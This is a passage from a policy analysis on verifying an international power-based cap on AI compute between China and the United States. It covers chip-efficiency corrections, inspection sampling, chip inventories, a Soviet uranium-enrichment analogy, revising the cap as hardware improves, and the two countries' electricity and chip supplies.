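Errors in the correction would also be easier to exploit than random measurement errors. The congressional study noted that a country planning to cheat could not rely on random errors, because nobody knows in advance which side they will favor. A wrong chip ratio is a systematic error that always favors the same side at every site, and a government that knew its own hardware well would know which side that was. Calibration removes this error only for the hardware tested. A good result for one CloudMatrix system in Inner Mongolia would not show whether the next building held CloudMatrix systems, Atlas 950 cabinets or Nvidia racks.

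## Does an adjusted cap require counting the chips?

Every correction for chip efficiency assumes something about which chips draw the power, and a power meter can't identify them. Critics could argue that this makes the meter redundant. To convert megawatts into compute, a government would first have to establish which chips the other side has and how many, and it could then multiply the number of chips by their peak rate without measuring electricity. In the base case, roughly 50,000 GB200 chips at 2.5 petaFLOP/s each come to about 125 exaFLOP/s, which matches the figure calculated from power to within rounding.

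This argument implies that an adjusted power cap amounts to a chip count. Scher and Thiergart gave a related reason for tracking chips instead of buildings, that chips are closer to the activity a treaty would regulate. But treating an adjusted cap as a chip count assumes that every correction needs a complete inventory, when only one of the four does. It also assumes that a complete inventory would give a treaty partner all the information it needs, but no inventory shows which chips are switched on.

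### How much counting each correction needs

| Correction | What inspectors must find out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for each chip type | How much power each type draws at every site | Full count |
| Fleet average | Each type's share of the country's AI power | Random sample |
| Negotiated ratio | Nothing about the fleet | None |
| Best-chip rule | The best performance per watt of any available chip | None |

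The collapse argument is right that a cap adjusted by coefficients requires counting the chips. A government has to report the power of each type of system separately, so inspectors would need to know what is installed at every site. They could calculate peak compute directly from the same records, and the power reading would only be a check on those records.

To calculate a fleet average, inspectors need each system's share of the power, which they can estimate from a random sample. Suppose a country declares 1 GW of IT load, or about 630,000 AI chips, with 70 percent of the power going to CloudMatrix systems and 30 percent to GB200 racks. Inspectors could look inside 400 randomly chosen cabinets, with each cabinet's chance of selection proportional to its power draw. Their estimate of CloudMatrix's share would be within about 4.5 percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20, which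 would put the resulting cap within about 4 percent of the correct value. With 100 cabinets, that margin would be about 8 percent.

After such an inspection, the inspectors would know the mix of chips but not the number. To find the country's total compute, they would have to multiply the chips' average efficiency by the metered power. For example, 1 GW at 0.75 teraFLOP/s per watt gives 750 exaFLOP/s. The argument that an adjusted cap collapses into a chip count fails here, because the meters supply the total power and nobody has to count the chips.

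The errors would be this small only if the cabinets were spread over many buildings. An operator may fill a whole building with one type of system, and inspectors would then learn no more from opening 40 cabinets there than from opening one. If the 400 cabinets came from ten such buildings, the cap could be off by about a quarter. Inspectors could also sample only from declared sites, so a government that wanted its fleet to look inefficient could leave its best chips off the list.

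Neither a negotiated ratio nor the best-chip rule requires inspecting the chips, but for the 70/30 fleet each would miss the compute target by about 40 percent. The ratio would allow too much compute, and the best-chip rule would allow too little. The best-chip rule does give the other side a guarantee without inspections, because 100 MW of IT load cannot provide more than 124 exaFLOP/s unless it includes chips more efficient than the GB200.

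### What China's fleet contains

The error in a negotiated ratio depends on the makeup of China's fleet, which outsiders know only in part. Epoch AI's estimates for three Chinese sites show a mix of chips. Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab use Huawei's Ascend chips, and Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20. Together the sites have 560 MW of IT load and about 236,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits. The Nvidia chips use 30 percent of the power and provide 14 percent of the compute. Three sites are a weak basis for a national figure, since the chips Huawei is producing in 2026 would alone draw about 2.3 GW, four times the load of these sites.

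Even an accurate figure for Nvidia's share of the power would not settle the fleet's average efficiency, because Nvidia's chips differ so much from each other. Per megawatt, the H20s at Zhangbei provide a third as much compute as Bayin Ulanqab's Ascends, while the newer Nvidia chips at Abilene, Texas, provide more than twice as much. As an illustration, suppose that 70 percent of a fleet's power goes to Ascends as efficient as those at Bayin Ulanqab and the rest to Nvidia chips:

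| Nvidia chips in the fleet | Fleet average, H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|
| H20, as at Zhangbei | 450 |
| B200 and B300, as at Abilene | 760 |

The second fleet has 1.7 times the compute of the first on the same power. Inspectors would therefore have to record the exact model of each chip they sampled, and trade figures showing only how many Nvidia chips China had bought would not be enough.

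### How inspectors would count

Scher and Thiergart described a way to build an inventory with existing technology. Governments would declare the data centers that hold AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry of who owns them and where they are. Inspectors would then check that a random sample of the declared chips was present. Scher and Thiergart rated the registry highly feasible and estimated that it would take less than a year to develop. The hard part would be the starting count, because millions of AI chips already exist and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. New chips would be easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

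A chip could also report its own location, for example by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version of this was at least two years away. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

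In notes on its treaty draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI considers data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult. Power use would help mainly in finding the two largest sizes, which draw about 100 MW and 10 MW. MIRI suggests that governments could declare and centralize their chips in stages, starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and adding those above 10,000 in the next 30. It acknowledges that a staged process would give states more time to hide chips.

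Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations would satisfy neither side, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject tracking only new chips. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but in the researchers' view the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total.

Baker and colleagues treated hidden chips as a separate problem. Besides accounting for the work done at known data centers, inspectors would have to establish that nobody has undeclared data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, and the technical methods still need substantial research. Governments would therefore need years to build a trustworthy inventory, and until they do, the collapse argument compares a power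 cap with an inventory that nobody has.

### What a power reading adds to an inventory

An inventory shows how many chips a site could run, and a power reading limits how many are running. If a site declares 50,000 GB200 chips, which draw 100 MW when busy, and its meter shows an IT load of 10 MW, at most a tenth of the chips could be working at full power. If idle servers draw 20 percent of their rating, as Smith and colleagues assume, at least half of the chips must be switched off, because 50,000 idle chips would draw 20 MW. Under the arrangement in MIRI's notes, some chips would have to stay off if governments judged them unsafe to use. A meter at the site could confirm that they were off, and if its reading rose to 2 MW, no more than about 1,000 of the 50,000 chips could be running at full power.

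A reading can also show that a site contains more than it declares. Suppose an operator declares 100 CloudMatrix systems, with a peak of 30 exaFLOP/s. Sealed meters show that the site draws 90 MW at full load, and its PUE is 1.2:

> measured IT load: 90 MW ÷ 1.2 = 75 MW
>
> declared systems: 100 × 559 kW ≈ 56 MW
>
> unexplained: about 19 MW

The gap is too large to be a measurement error. Even if the PUE were anywhere from 1.15 to 1.25 and the CloudMatrix power figure were off by 10 percent, the unexplained load would be between 10 and 28 MW. The load could have an innocent explanation, such as storage or ordinary servers. It could also come from 34 more CloudMatrix systems, which would add 10 exaFLOP/s, or about 130 GB200 racks, which would add 24 exaFLOP/s. Inspectors would have to visit to find out, but they could use the gap to decide which site to visit.

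A meter reading that matches the declaration is weaker evidence. If the operator switched off all 100 systems and ran undeclared GB200 racks on the same 56 MW, the meter would show no change and the site would have 69 exaFLOP/s, 2.3 times the declared figure. The operator could also hide chips in the gap between average and maximum draw. A site that trains models might average 84 percent of its maximum, leaving about 9 MW, enough for about 60 GB200 racks with a combined 11 exaFLOP/s. Only an inspection inside the site would detect either method.

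Power readings also cover the time between inspections. Scher and Thiergart worried that operators could move chips out after a routine visit, use them elsewhere and return them before the next one. They suggested security cameras and controls around the site. If an operator removed a tenth of the GB200 racks from a busy 100 MW site, a meter would record a drop of about 10 MW within the hour. Customers might simply have had less work for the chips, so the drop would be a reason to ask questions or request a visit.

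Sampling declared chips cannot find chips at sites missing from the inventory. Power use may be the only physical sign of those sites that outsiders can see. Under MIRI's draft, a party could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious location, a right modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. An unexplained load of 20 MW would be a reason to request one.

Power readings cannot detect chips in storage. A warehouse with 690 unplugged GB200 racks draws almost no power, yet those racks could provide 124 exaFLOP/s once connected. The way to catch this is to track chips from the factory. Chip tracking could miss smuggled chips, but running 690 racks would take about 100 MW of IT power and matching cooling, and satellites can see equipment of that size. To use hidden chips on a large scale, a violator would have to evade both chip tracking and power monitoring.

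### Soviet uranium enrichment

American intelligence analysts faced a similar problem in the Cold War when they tried to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could enrich. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, the isotope that weapons need. The Manhattan Project had dropped centrifuges because they kept breaking down, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. It used gaseous diffusion instead, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers and takes enormous amounts of electricity. The Soviet Union also built diffusion plants, so analysts could estimate the plants' output from their power supply.

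In *The Decryption of a Picture*, CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt described how his colleague Charles Reeves estimated the power supply of the Soviet diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk. In 1958 Reeves found a magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid. Censors had taped over the names and meters, but a wall diagram showed power stations, substations and transmission lines. Reeves spent months matching it with Soviet technical journals, reports from returned prisoners of war and photographs from balloons. In April 1959 he estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. Photographs from a U-2 spy plane that summer showed that his estimate was only about 10 percent too high.

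Estimating uranium output from power was harder. Lowenhaupt wrote that a plant's output is "directly proportional to the amount of power it consumes", which is true only if its efficiency stays the same. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, American analysts had reasonably accurate figures in 1965 for the power going into Soviet diffusion plants, but their estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore output, were very uncertain.

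By a rough calculation, an analyst who knew almost exactly how much power the diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk drew could still have overestimated its capacity by a factor of 1.8 to 3.5. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts diffusion at about 2,500 kWh per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment. At that rate, a plant that drew 900 MW all year would produce about 3.2 million SWU. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimated Verkh Neyvinsk's diffusion capacity at 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962. Some of the electricity may have served other purposes, which would explain part of the gap.

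Centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas at high speed, made the power figure much less useful. The World Nuclear Association and La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity* both give about 50 kWh per SWU for modern centrifuges, a fiftieth of the figure for diffusion. France's Georges Besse diffusion plant needed the output of three or four nuclear reactors at full capacity. The centrifuge plant that replaced it can produce 7.5 million SWU a year, which at 50 kWh each would take about 43 MW. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, reported that the electricity used for enrichment fell about tenfold as the Soviet Union completed the switch to centrifuges, while capacity rose two to three times. Each unit of work therefore took roughly 20 to 30 times less power.

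The switch to centrifuges began at Novouralsk, which the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk. A pilot centrifuge plant started there in 1957, before Reeves found his photograph. Bukharin dates the first large centrifuge plant to 1962–64 and Podvig to 1964–66. Podvig estimates that it raised the site's capacity by about 40 percent, or 0.72 million SWU a year. A plant of that size would draw about 4 MW with modern centrifuges and about 205 MW with diffusion. Early centrifuges probably used more than modern ones, but even 40 MW would have been well within a 15 percent error on a 900 MW load.

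American analysts did not detect the change. In a July 1964 intelligence estimate, they judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. When Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had worked on the Soviet program, patented a centrifuge in the West, Soviet managers decided not to react because they did not want to reveal that they were using the technology. They also put centrifuges inside diffusion buildings, where aerial photographs could not show them. Centrifuges' low power demand made small secret plants possible too. According to a declassified American document published by the National Security Archive (2022), a centrifuge plant able to supply a small number of weapons would need only about 3 MW, which is below the 10 MW at which satellites reliably find data centers.

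Evidence from people and objects sometimes revealed more than power use did. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recounts how the CIA obtained a fur hat from a man who had lived in the Siberian city of Tomsk. Laboratories found traces of slightly enriched uranium on it, without the isotope U-236 that fallout or a reactor would have left. This indicated that a plant near the city was separating U-235, and U-2 photographs confirmed it in 1957. The photographs could not show how long each part of the site had been running, but a defector who had worked on its construction supplied many of the dates. Purchase records and data center technicians could provide similar evidence about chips.

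AI chips are an easier case than enrichment because their efficiency varies less and manufacturers publish it. Among the real sites Epoch AI has studied, compute per megawatt differs by a factor of 6.5, compared with a factor of 50 between the two enrichment methods. The Soviet case shows where random sampling would stop working. At Novouralsk in the mid-1960s, the new centrifuges would have provided more than a quarter of the capacity on about 0.5 percent of the power, if they were as efficient as modern ones. Inspectors who chose 400 points in proportion to power would have expected to find centrifuges at only about two of them, with roughly a one-in-six chance of finding none. A GB200 rack hidden among CloudMatrix systems is much easier to find this way, because it does only 2.3 times as much work per watt. If one side developed a chip tens of times more efficient than the rest of its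 fleet, inspectors would have to sample by floor space or number of cabinets as well as by power.

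## Lowering the cap as chips improve

Even a correct conversion from megawatts to compute goes out of date, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes a doubling about every two years. At that rate, a site capped at 1 GW of IT load could hold 5.4 times as much compute after five years. A treaty meant to hold compute constant would have to lower the cap every year:

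> cap after n years = starting cap ÷ (1 + yearly efficiency gain)^n

Epoch AI published its figure in October 2024, before it had power data for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and other measurements suggest a slower pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) divided the peak rate of leading AI systems by their total power, including data center overhead, and found a gain of 34 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. According to SemiAnalysis figures relayed in gu-log's blog post *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), the peak 8-bit compute per watt of Nvidia's chips rose 47 percent from the H100's generation to Blackwell and 83 percent from Blackwell to Rubin, the newest generation. With two years between generations, that averages 28 percent a year.

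The table gives the schedule for each rate.

| Years after signing | Compute in a fixed 1 GW, at 40% a year | Cap that holds compute constant, at 40% | At 34% | At 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1 | 1.4 | 714 MW | 746 MW | 781 MW |
| 2 | 2.0 | 510 MW | 557 MW | 610 MW |
| 3 | 2.7 | 364 MW | 416 MW | 477 MW |
| 4 | 3.8 | 260 MW | 310 MW | 373 MW |
| 5 | 5.4 | 186 MW | 231 MW | 291 MW |

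These figures are for an operator that replaces every chip every year, which few would do. If an operator under a fixed cap replaced a fifth of its hardware each year, its compute would rise to 3.1 times its starting level in five years instead of 5.4 times, because the site would still contain chips up to four years old.

A fixed power cap would slow the growth of compute, even though it would allow more compute as chips improved. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that AI compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Five more years at that pace would multiply capacity by about 119, compared with 5.4 under a fixed power cap. A fixed cap may therefore be enough if drafters want to slow the growth of compute, and they need a falling cap only if they want to stop it.

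### Early results from Nvidia's Vera Rubin

The first tests of Nvidia's new rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, fit the 40 percent trend at ordinary speeds. The cloud company CoreWeave ran the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack and measured its output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300 NVL72, an updated version of the GB200. When each user received up to 100 tokens per second, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, which is also the gain that two years of 40 percent improvements would give.

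Near 200 tokens per second per user, Rubin's lead grew to about fourfold. Serving each user faster means handling fewer users at once, which reduces output per chip much more steeply on the GB300 than on Rubin. The widely quoted figure of 5.4 times is for 300 tokens per second per user, a speed the GB300 can barely reach and the GB200 can't.

CoreWeave's chart shows larger multiples because it compares Rubin with a GB200 running software from 2025. There, Rubin's output per megawatt is just under 3 times the GB200's at low speeds, about 10 times at 150 tokens per second and 6 times near 200. At 150 tokens per second, Rubin's output per megawatt is at most about 4 times the GB300's, so the older generation must have improved by a factor of at least 2.5. Some of that gain came from the GB300's better hardware, but Ibarra and colleagues stressed that the GB200 baseline used a year-old software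 stack. They expect Rubin's output to rise in the same way as engineers tune its software.

Software gains loosen a cap even if no one adds chips. They don't change power use or the chips' peak rate, so a cap in megawatts or FLOP/s wouldn't account for them. Chip features other than peak rate also matter. Epoch AI reported in November that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, 1.8 times as much as compute capacity had.

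Marketing figures are a poor guide to how far a cap should fall. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* advertises up to 50 times the output per megawatt for Blackwell over the previous generation. Dividing a 1 GW cap by 50 would leave 20 MW, whereas adjusting it for the 47 percent gain in peak rate would leave 680 MW.

### Gains from better training methods

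Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and no hardware unit measures this. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he added that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. Because he said "most", the largest models may have used more. Still, a 10 MW site of GB200 systems, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could complete a run of that size in about 230 days at 40 percent utilization.

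MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. Combined with a 40 percent annual gain in chip efficiency, that cuts the power needed by a factor of 4.2 a year. A cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall from 1 GW to 57 MW after two years and to 0.8 MW after five, which is far too little for anyone to detect from outside. MIRI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At 16-fold, with the same chip gains, the cap would reach 2 MW after two years. All these rates apply to matching earlier models, which is easier than building a better one.

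A power cap would slow this progress somewhat, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, modeled software progress as proportional to research labor raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. Under that formula, halving research compute while labor stays the same slows progress by about 27 percent. A cap on a country's total power would cover research compute, most of which a limit on the size of training runs would miss. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reported that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

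### When one country's chips improve faster

A fixed ratio between two countries' caps stays correct only if their chips improve at the same pace:

> ratio after n years = starting ratio × ((1 + Nvidia's yearly gain) ÷ (1 + Huawei's yearly gain))^n

Suppose Nvidia's efficiency rises 40 percent a year and Huawei's 20 percent. A true efficiency ratio of 2.3 would become 5.0 after five years. If the treaty still used 2.3, China would have 46 percent as much compute as the United States.

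The companies' plans suggest that the ratio will jump up and down rather than change steadily. Nvidia is moving from Blackwell to Rubin, and Huawei's Ascend 960DT is due in early 2027. The next table shows how many times as much power Huawei's system would need as Nvidia's for the same 8-bit compute, assuming that the 83 percent gain applies to whole Rubin racks. The 960DT has two rows because its power draw is still unknown.

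| Huawei system | Compared with GB200 | Compared with Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 960DT, same power per chip as the Atlas 950 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 960DT, twice the power per chip | 3.9 | 7.1 |

Suppose the treaty fixed the ratio at 4.2, with 100 MW for the United States and 420 MW for China. If American operators switched to Rubin first, China would have 54 percent as much compute as the United States. If Chinese operators switched to the 960DT first and it drew no more power than its predecessor, China would have 2.2 times as much. Once both had switched, China would have between 59 and 118 percent as much, depending on the 960DT's power.

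Nvidia's next generation of chips, Feynman, has a completely new architecture. Ibarra and colleagues expect that engineers will have to rewrite much of the low-level software for it, as they did for Blackwell. A comparison made soon after Feynman's launch would therefore probably understate what it can eventually do.

### Rules for revising the cap

Drafters could lower the caps on a fixed schedule, tie them to the best chip on sale, review them periodically or ban upgrades at capped sites. The table below continues the illustration with gains of 40 and 20 percent. Both countries start with equal compute, set to 100, and install their latest domestic chips every year unless the treaty forbids it.

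| Rule | American compute after five years | Chinese compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed caps | 538 | 249 |
| One schedule for both countries, falling at the 40% rate | 100 | 46 |
| Both caps tied to the best chip on sale | 100 | 46 |
| A separate schedule for each country's chips | 100 | 100 |
| Review every two years that resets both to 100 | 140 | 120 |
| Ban on upgrades | 100 | 100 |

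**A falling schedule** is the simplest rule to write, and operators would know years ahead how much power they could use. But it would be expensive for anyone who kept older chips. A 1 GW site of GB200 systems has about 500,000 chips, and under the 40 percent schedule the operator would have to switch off 29 percent of them after a year. At roughly $40,000 each, Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's similar B300, those idle chips would have cost about $5.7 billion.

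The governments would argue mainly about how fast the cap should fall. If the treaty assumed that chip efficiency would rise 40 percent a year and it rose 28 percent, an operator with the newest chips would have 64 percent of its original compute after five years. If the two rates were reversed, it would have 57 percent more than it started with. Chips also improve in jumps, so a smooth schedule would be tightest just before each new generation arrives. A single schedule would hurt a country whose chips improved slowly and reward one that was catching up. If Huawei's efficiency rose 50 percent a year under a 40 percent schedule, Chinese compute would be 41 percent above its starting level after five years. Separate schedules would remove both effects, but each government would then want a low forecast for its own chips.

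**An index tied to the best chip on sale** would use measurements instead of forecasts, but it would require testing every important new chip. The choice of test would be contentious because it would greatly change the cap. Moving from Blackwell to Rubin would cut a 1 GW cap to 546 MW if negotiators used the peak 8-bit rate, to about 500 MW if they used output at ordinary speeds, and to 250 MW if they used output near 200 tokens per second. Nvidia advertises up to ten times the output, which would cut the cap to 100 MW. A possible alternative is Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which compares hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

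"On sale" would also need a definition. A company that designs its own chips, as Amazon does, could keep its best ones off the market and out of the index. China's objection to the best-chip rule would apply too. On the peak-rate test, Rubin's release would cut every Chinese operator's compute by 45 percent even though its hardware had not changed. Nvidia would also dislike the rule, since each new product would lower its existing customers' caps.

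Periodic review lets governments correct earlier mistakes and account for software, but the caps loosen between reviews as chips improve. If reviews came every two years and efficiency rose 40 percent a year, American compute would nearly double before each reset. The side gaining from a delay could also block agreement. To discourage that, the treaty could default to the falling schedule whenever a review fails.

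A dispute over American AI law suggests how such reviews might go. California and New York use 10^26 training operations as a threshold for safety duties. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10^25, because the higher one misses capable models. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He estimated that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, at least ten times what Anthropic reports for most of its own. Governments reviewing a power cap would have similar disagreements about the facts, with less access to each other's data. A country that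 was catching up could argue its case at each review, though it would probably have less leverage than the leader.

**A ban on upgrades** would keep the conversion between megawatts and compute accurate, because the chips at capped sites would stay the same. It would also stop the American side from getting further ahead, which Chinese officials might value. But operators would have to keep running outdated hardware. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that producing text on Rubin costs about a third less than on the GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about two thirds less at 200.

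Since power meters can't detect a change of chips, inspectors would need a record of the chips at each capped site and regular checks against it. The two sides would also argue about repairs, because once a manufacturer stops making a model, an operator whose chip fails must either install a newer one or leave the slot empty. New sites would need a separate rule, or operators would close old buildings and open new ones with better chips. The ban would also prevent a country from catching up. Chinese sites would have to keep their CloudMatrix systems after the 960DT arrived, and Huawei would lose much of the domestic demand that pays for its next generation of chips.

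## Negotiating a power cap between China and the United States

A power cap constrains a country only if the country would otherwise exceed it. The United States has plenty of efficient AI chips but struggles to connect them to its grid. China adds power plants very quickly but is short of chips, and its CloudMatrix systems use about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 for the same work. An equal cap could therefore hold back American companies immediately and Chinese companies only years later.

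### Electricity supply in the two countries

According to Delaware Valley Journal, a regional American news site, China generates about a third of the world's electricity. It connected 429 GW of new capacity to its grid in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States did. Wind and solar made up 83 percent of that, and they produce well below their rated capacity over a year. But China also added 54 GW of coal and gas plants, which can run day and night. All the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would draw about 2.3 GW, or nearly 3 GW with cooling. That is about 5 percent of the coal and gas capacity China added in 2024.

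Factories and homes also need some of the new capacity. The evidence that AI companies can get enough power is partly anecdotal. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote that people "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025).

In the United States, electricity demand is growing after decades of little change. The EIA expects electricity use to rise from 4,268 TWh in 2026 to 4,391 TWh in 2027, according to the World Economic Forum, an increase equal to a constant draw of 14 GW. Fortune (2026) cites a projection that data centers will use nearly 12 percent of American electricity by 2030, almost six times their share in 2018. Peak demand matters more to grid operators than the annual total, and forecasts of its growth by 2030 range from 103 to 197 GW, according to Phenomenal World (2026).

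According to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026), the United States is short of electricity only in particular regions, where developers finish data centers before utilities finish the plants and lines to supply them. For example, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was under construction, The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight buildings until new transmission lines were ready, which would take years. Oracle's Larry Ellison had talked of twenty buildings. Transformers were so hard to get that an OpenAI manager said the company had almost considered assembling its own.

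Many developers plan to generate power on site instead. According to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, most of the planned on-site gas plants are in the United States, but satellite tracking shows that many are still at an early stage. The power draw of AI data centers also changes quickly and by large amounts, which makes it hard for a private plant to supply them reliably.

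Electricity prices affect households more than AI companies. American utilities asked regulators for a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, and about one household in six was behind on its utility bills, according to Phenomenal World. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that power generation is only about 7 percent of a data center developer's total cost.

Chinese operators pay less for electricity in some regions, and the government also uses electricity prices to promote domestic chips. Journalists reported in November 2025 that several provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Tech Trenches' blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* also describes the Chinese state as subsidizing power for AI. With a 50 percent discount, a CloudMatrix operator would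 pay about 1.15 times as much for electricity per operation as a GB200 operator paying full price. A 57 percent discount would cancel the difference. Under a power cap, however, CloudMatrix would still need 2.3 times as many megawatts as GB200 for the same amount of compute, whatever the discount.

### Does power limit American AI?

How much the United States would give up under a cap depends on how fast its AI capacity could grow without one. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a paper by Maryam Cope for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that power has replaced chips as the limit on how quickly companies can bring new compute into service. Her "Watt's Law" is a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which she would measure in tokens per joule. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also calls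 electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. AI companies give the same warning, as Ostrovsky notes, though they would benefit from faster permits and connections.

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. One reason to agree is that AI companies can afford to pay more to get power sooner. By the Dwarkesh Podcast's figures, doubling the cost of generation would raise its share of a data center's cost from 7 to about 14 percent, which could be worth paying to avoid leaving the chips idle. If the largest cloud companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of gas generation, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of the turbine makers' investment at its current rate.

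The existing grid also has spare capacity, because utilities built it for a few hours of peak demand. Epoch AI found about 800 MW at Rock Springs, a Maryland gas plant that generates only 2 percent of the electricity it could in a year. Solar can grow quickly too. Works in Progress reports that peak solar output on the Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. By then, power at 1 p.m. was worth only 39 percent as much as in the most expensive hour, down from 93 percent in 2020. Data centers that run all night would need batteries or gas in addition to cheap midday power.

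Events in 2026 so far favor Epoch AI. In April it put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.3 GW, and it now estimates 824 MW of IT load there, so one site added at least half a gigawatt within the year. CSIS could still be right about the years ahead, since the next buildings at Abilene depend on transmission lines that don't exist yet. *The real bottleneck*, a blog post by fullmetalresearcher that cites Epoch AI's newsletter, found the American power system more flexible than the most pessimistic forecasts suggest, but warned that the United States would close the gap with China only if it treated energy with the same urgency.

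American negotiators would draw opposite conclusions from the CSIS and Epoch AI readings. If CSIS is right, a cap near the level that utilities could connect anyway would restrict the United States little, and it would stop China from making up for weak chips with abundant electricity. If Epoch AI is right, the cap would prevent growth that American companies would otherwise achieve, and China would give up much less.

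### China's shortage of chips

Newer evidence supports Patel and colleagues' view that China is short of chips rather than power. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed its global launch of AI chips in September 2026 because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. Manufacturing is a large part of the problem. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, spends 40 to 50 percent more than Taiwan's TSMC to make chips on a 5-nanometer-class process. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's.

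Abilene alone draws about 1.5 times as much power as the more than 1,000 supernodes that Huawei's customers already have (0.56 GW if all are full CloudMatrix systems), and it has more than three times the compute. It has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits, compared with roughly 840,000 for all the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, counting INT8 for the older Ascend 910C. Smaller Chinese chipmakers probably don't make enough chips to change the comparison much.

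China's chip shortage is partly a choice. The United States lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 under license, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that few had ordered it, as they try to build their own hardware and software (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought they were "probably many years behind." The H200 has the same peak rate as the H100. At 1 kW per chip, it does about 1.8 times as much work per watt as CloudMatrix. Without a power cap, China can make up for the difference by using more electricity. A binding cap would prevent that, which would make American chips more valuable to China.

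### Three versions of the cap

The illustration below compares versions of the cap using a rough starting point for each country, since public data don't support precise ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the American share of the world's AI buildout at almost three quarters as of May 2025. That share of the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for all AI chips at the end of that year is about 22 GW, or 19 GW without cooling, which the illustration rounds to 20 GW of IT load. China's total is harder to estimate. The three Chinese sites that Epoch AI has studied draw 0.56 GW, and Huawei's 2026 chips would draw another 2.3 GW. The illustration assumes 4 GW, which could be wrong by a factor of two.

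It also treats all American hardware as GB200 systems and all Chinese hardware as CloudMatrix systems, and it leaves out data centers abroad. The compute figures are in peak BF16 exaFLOP/s.

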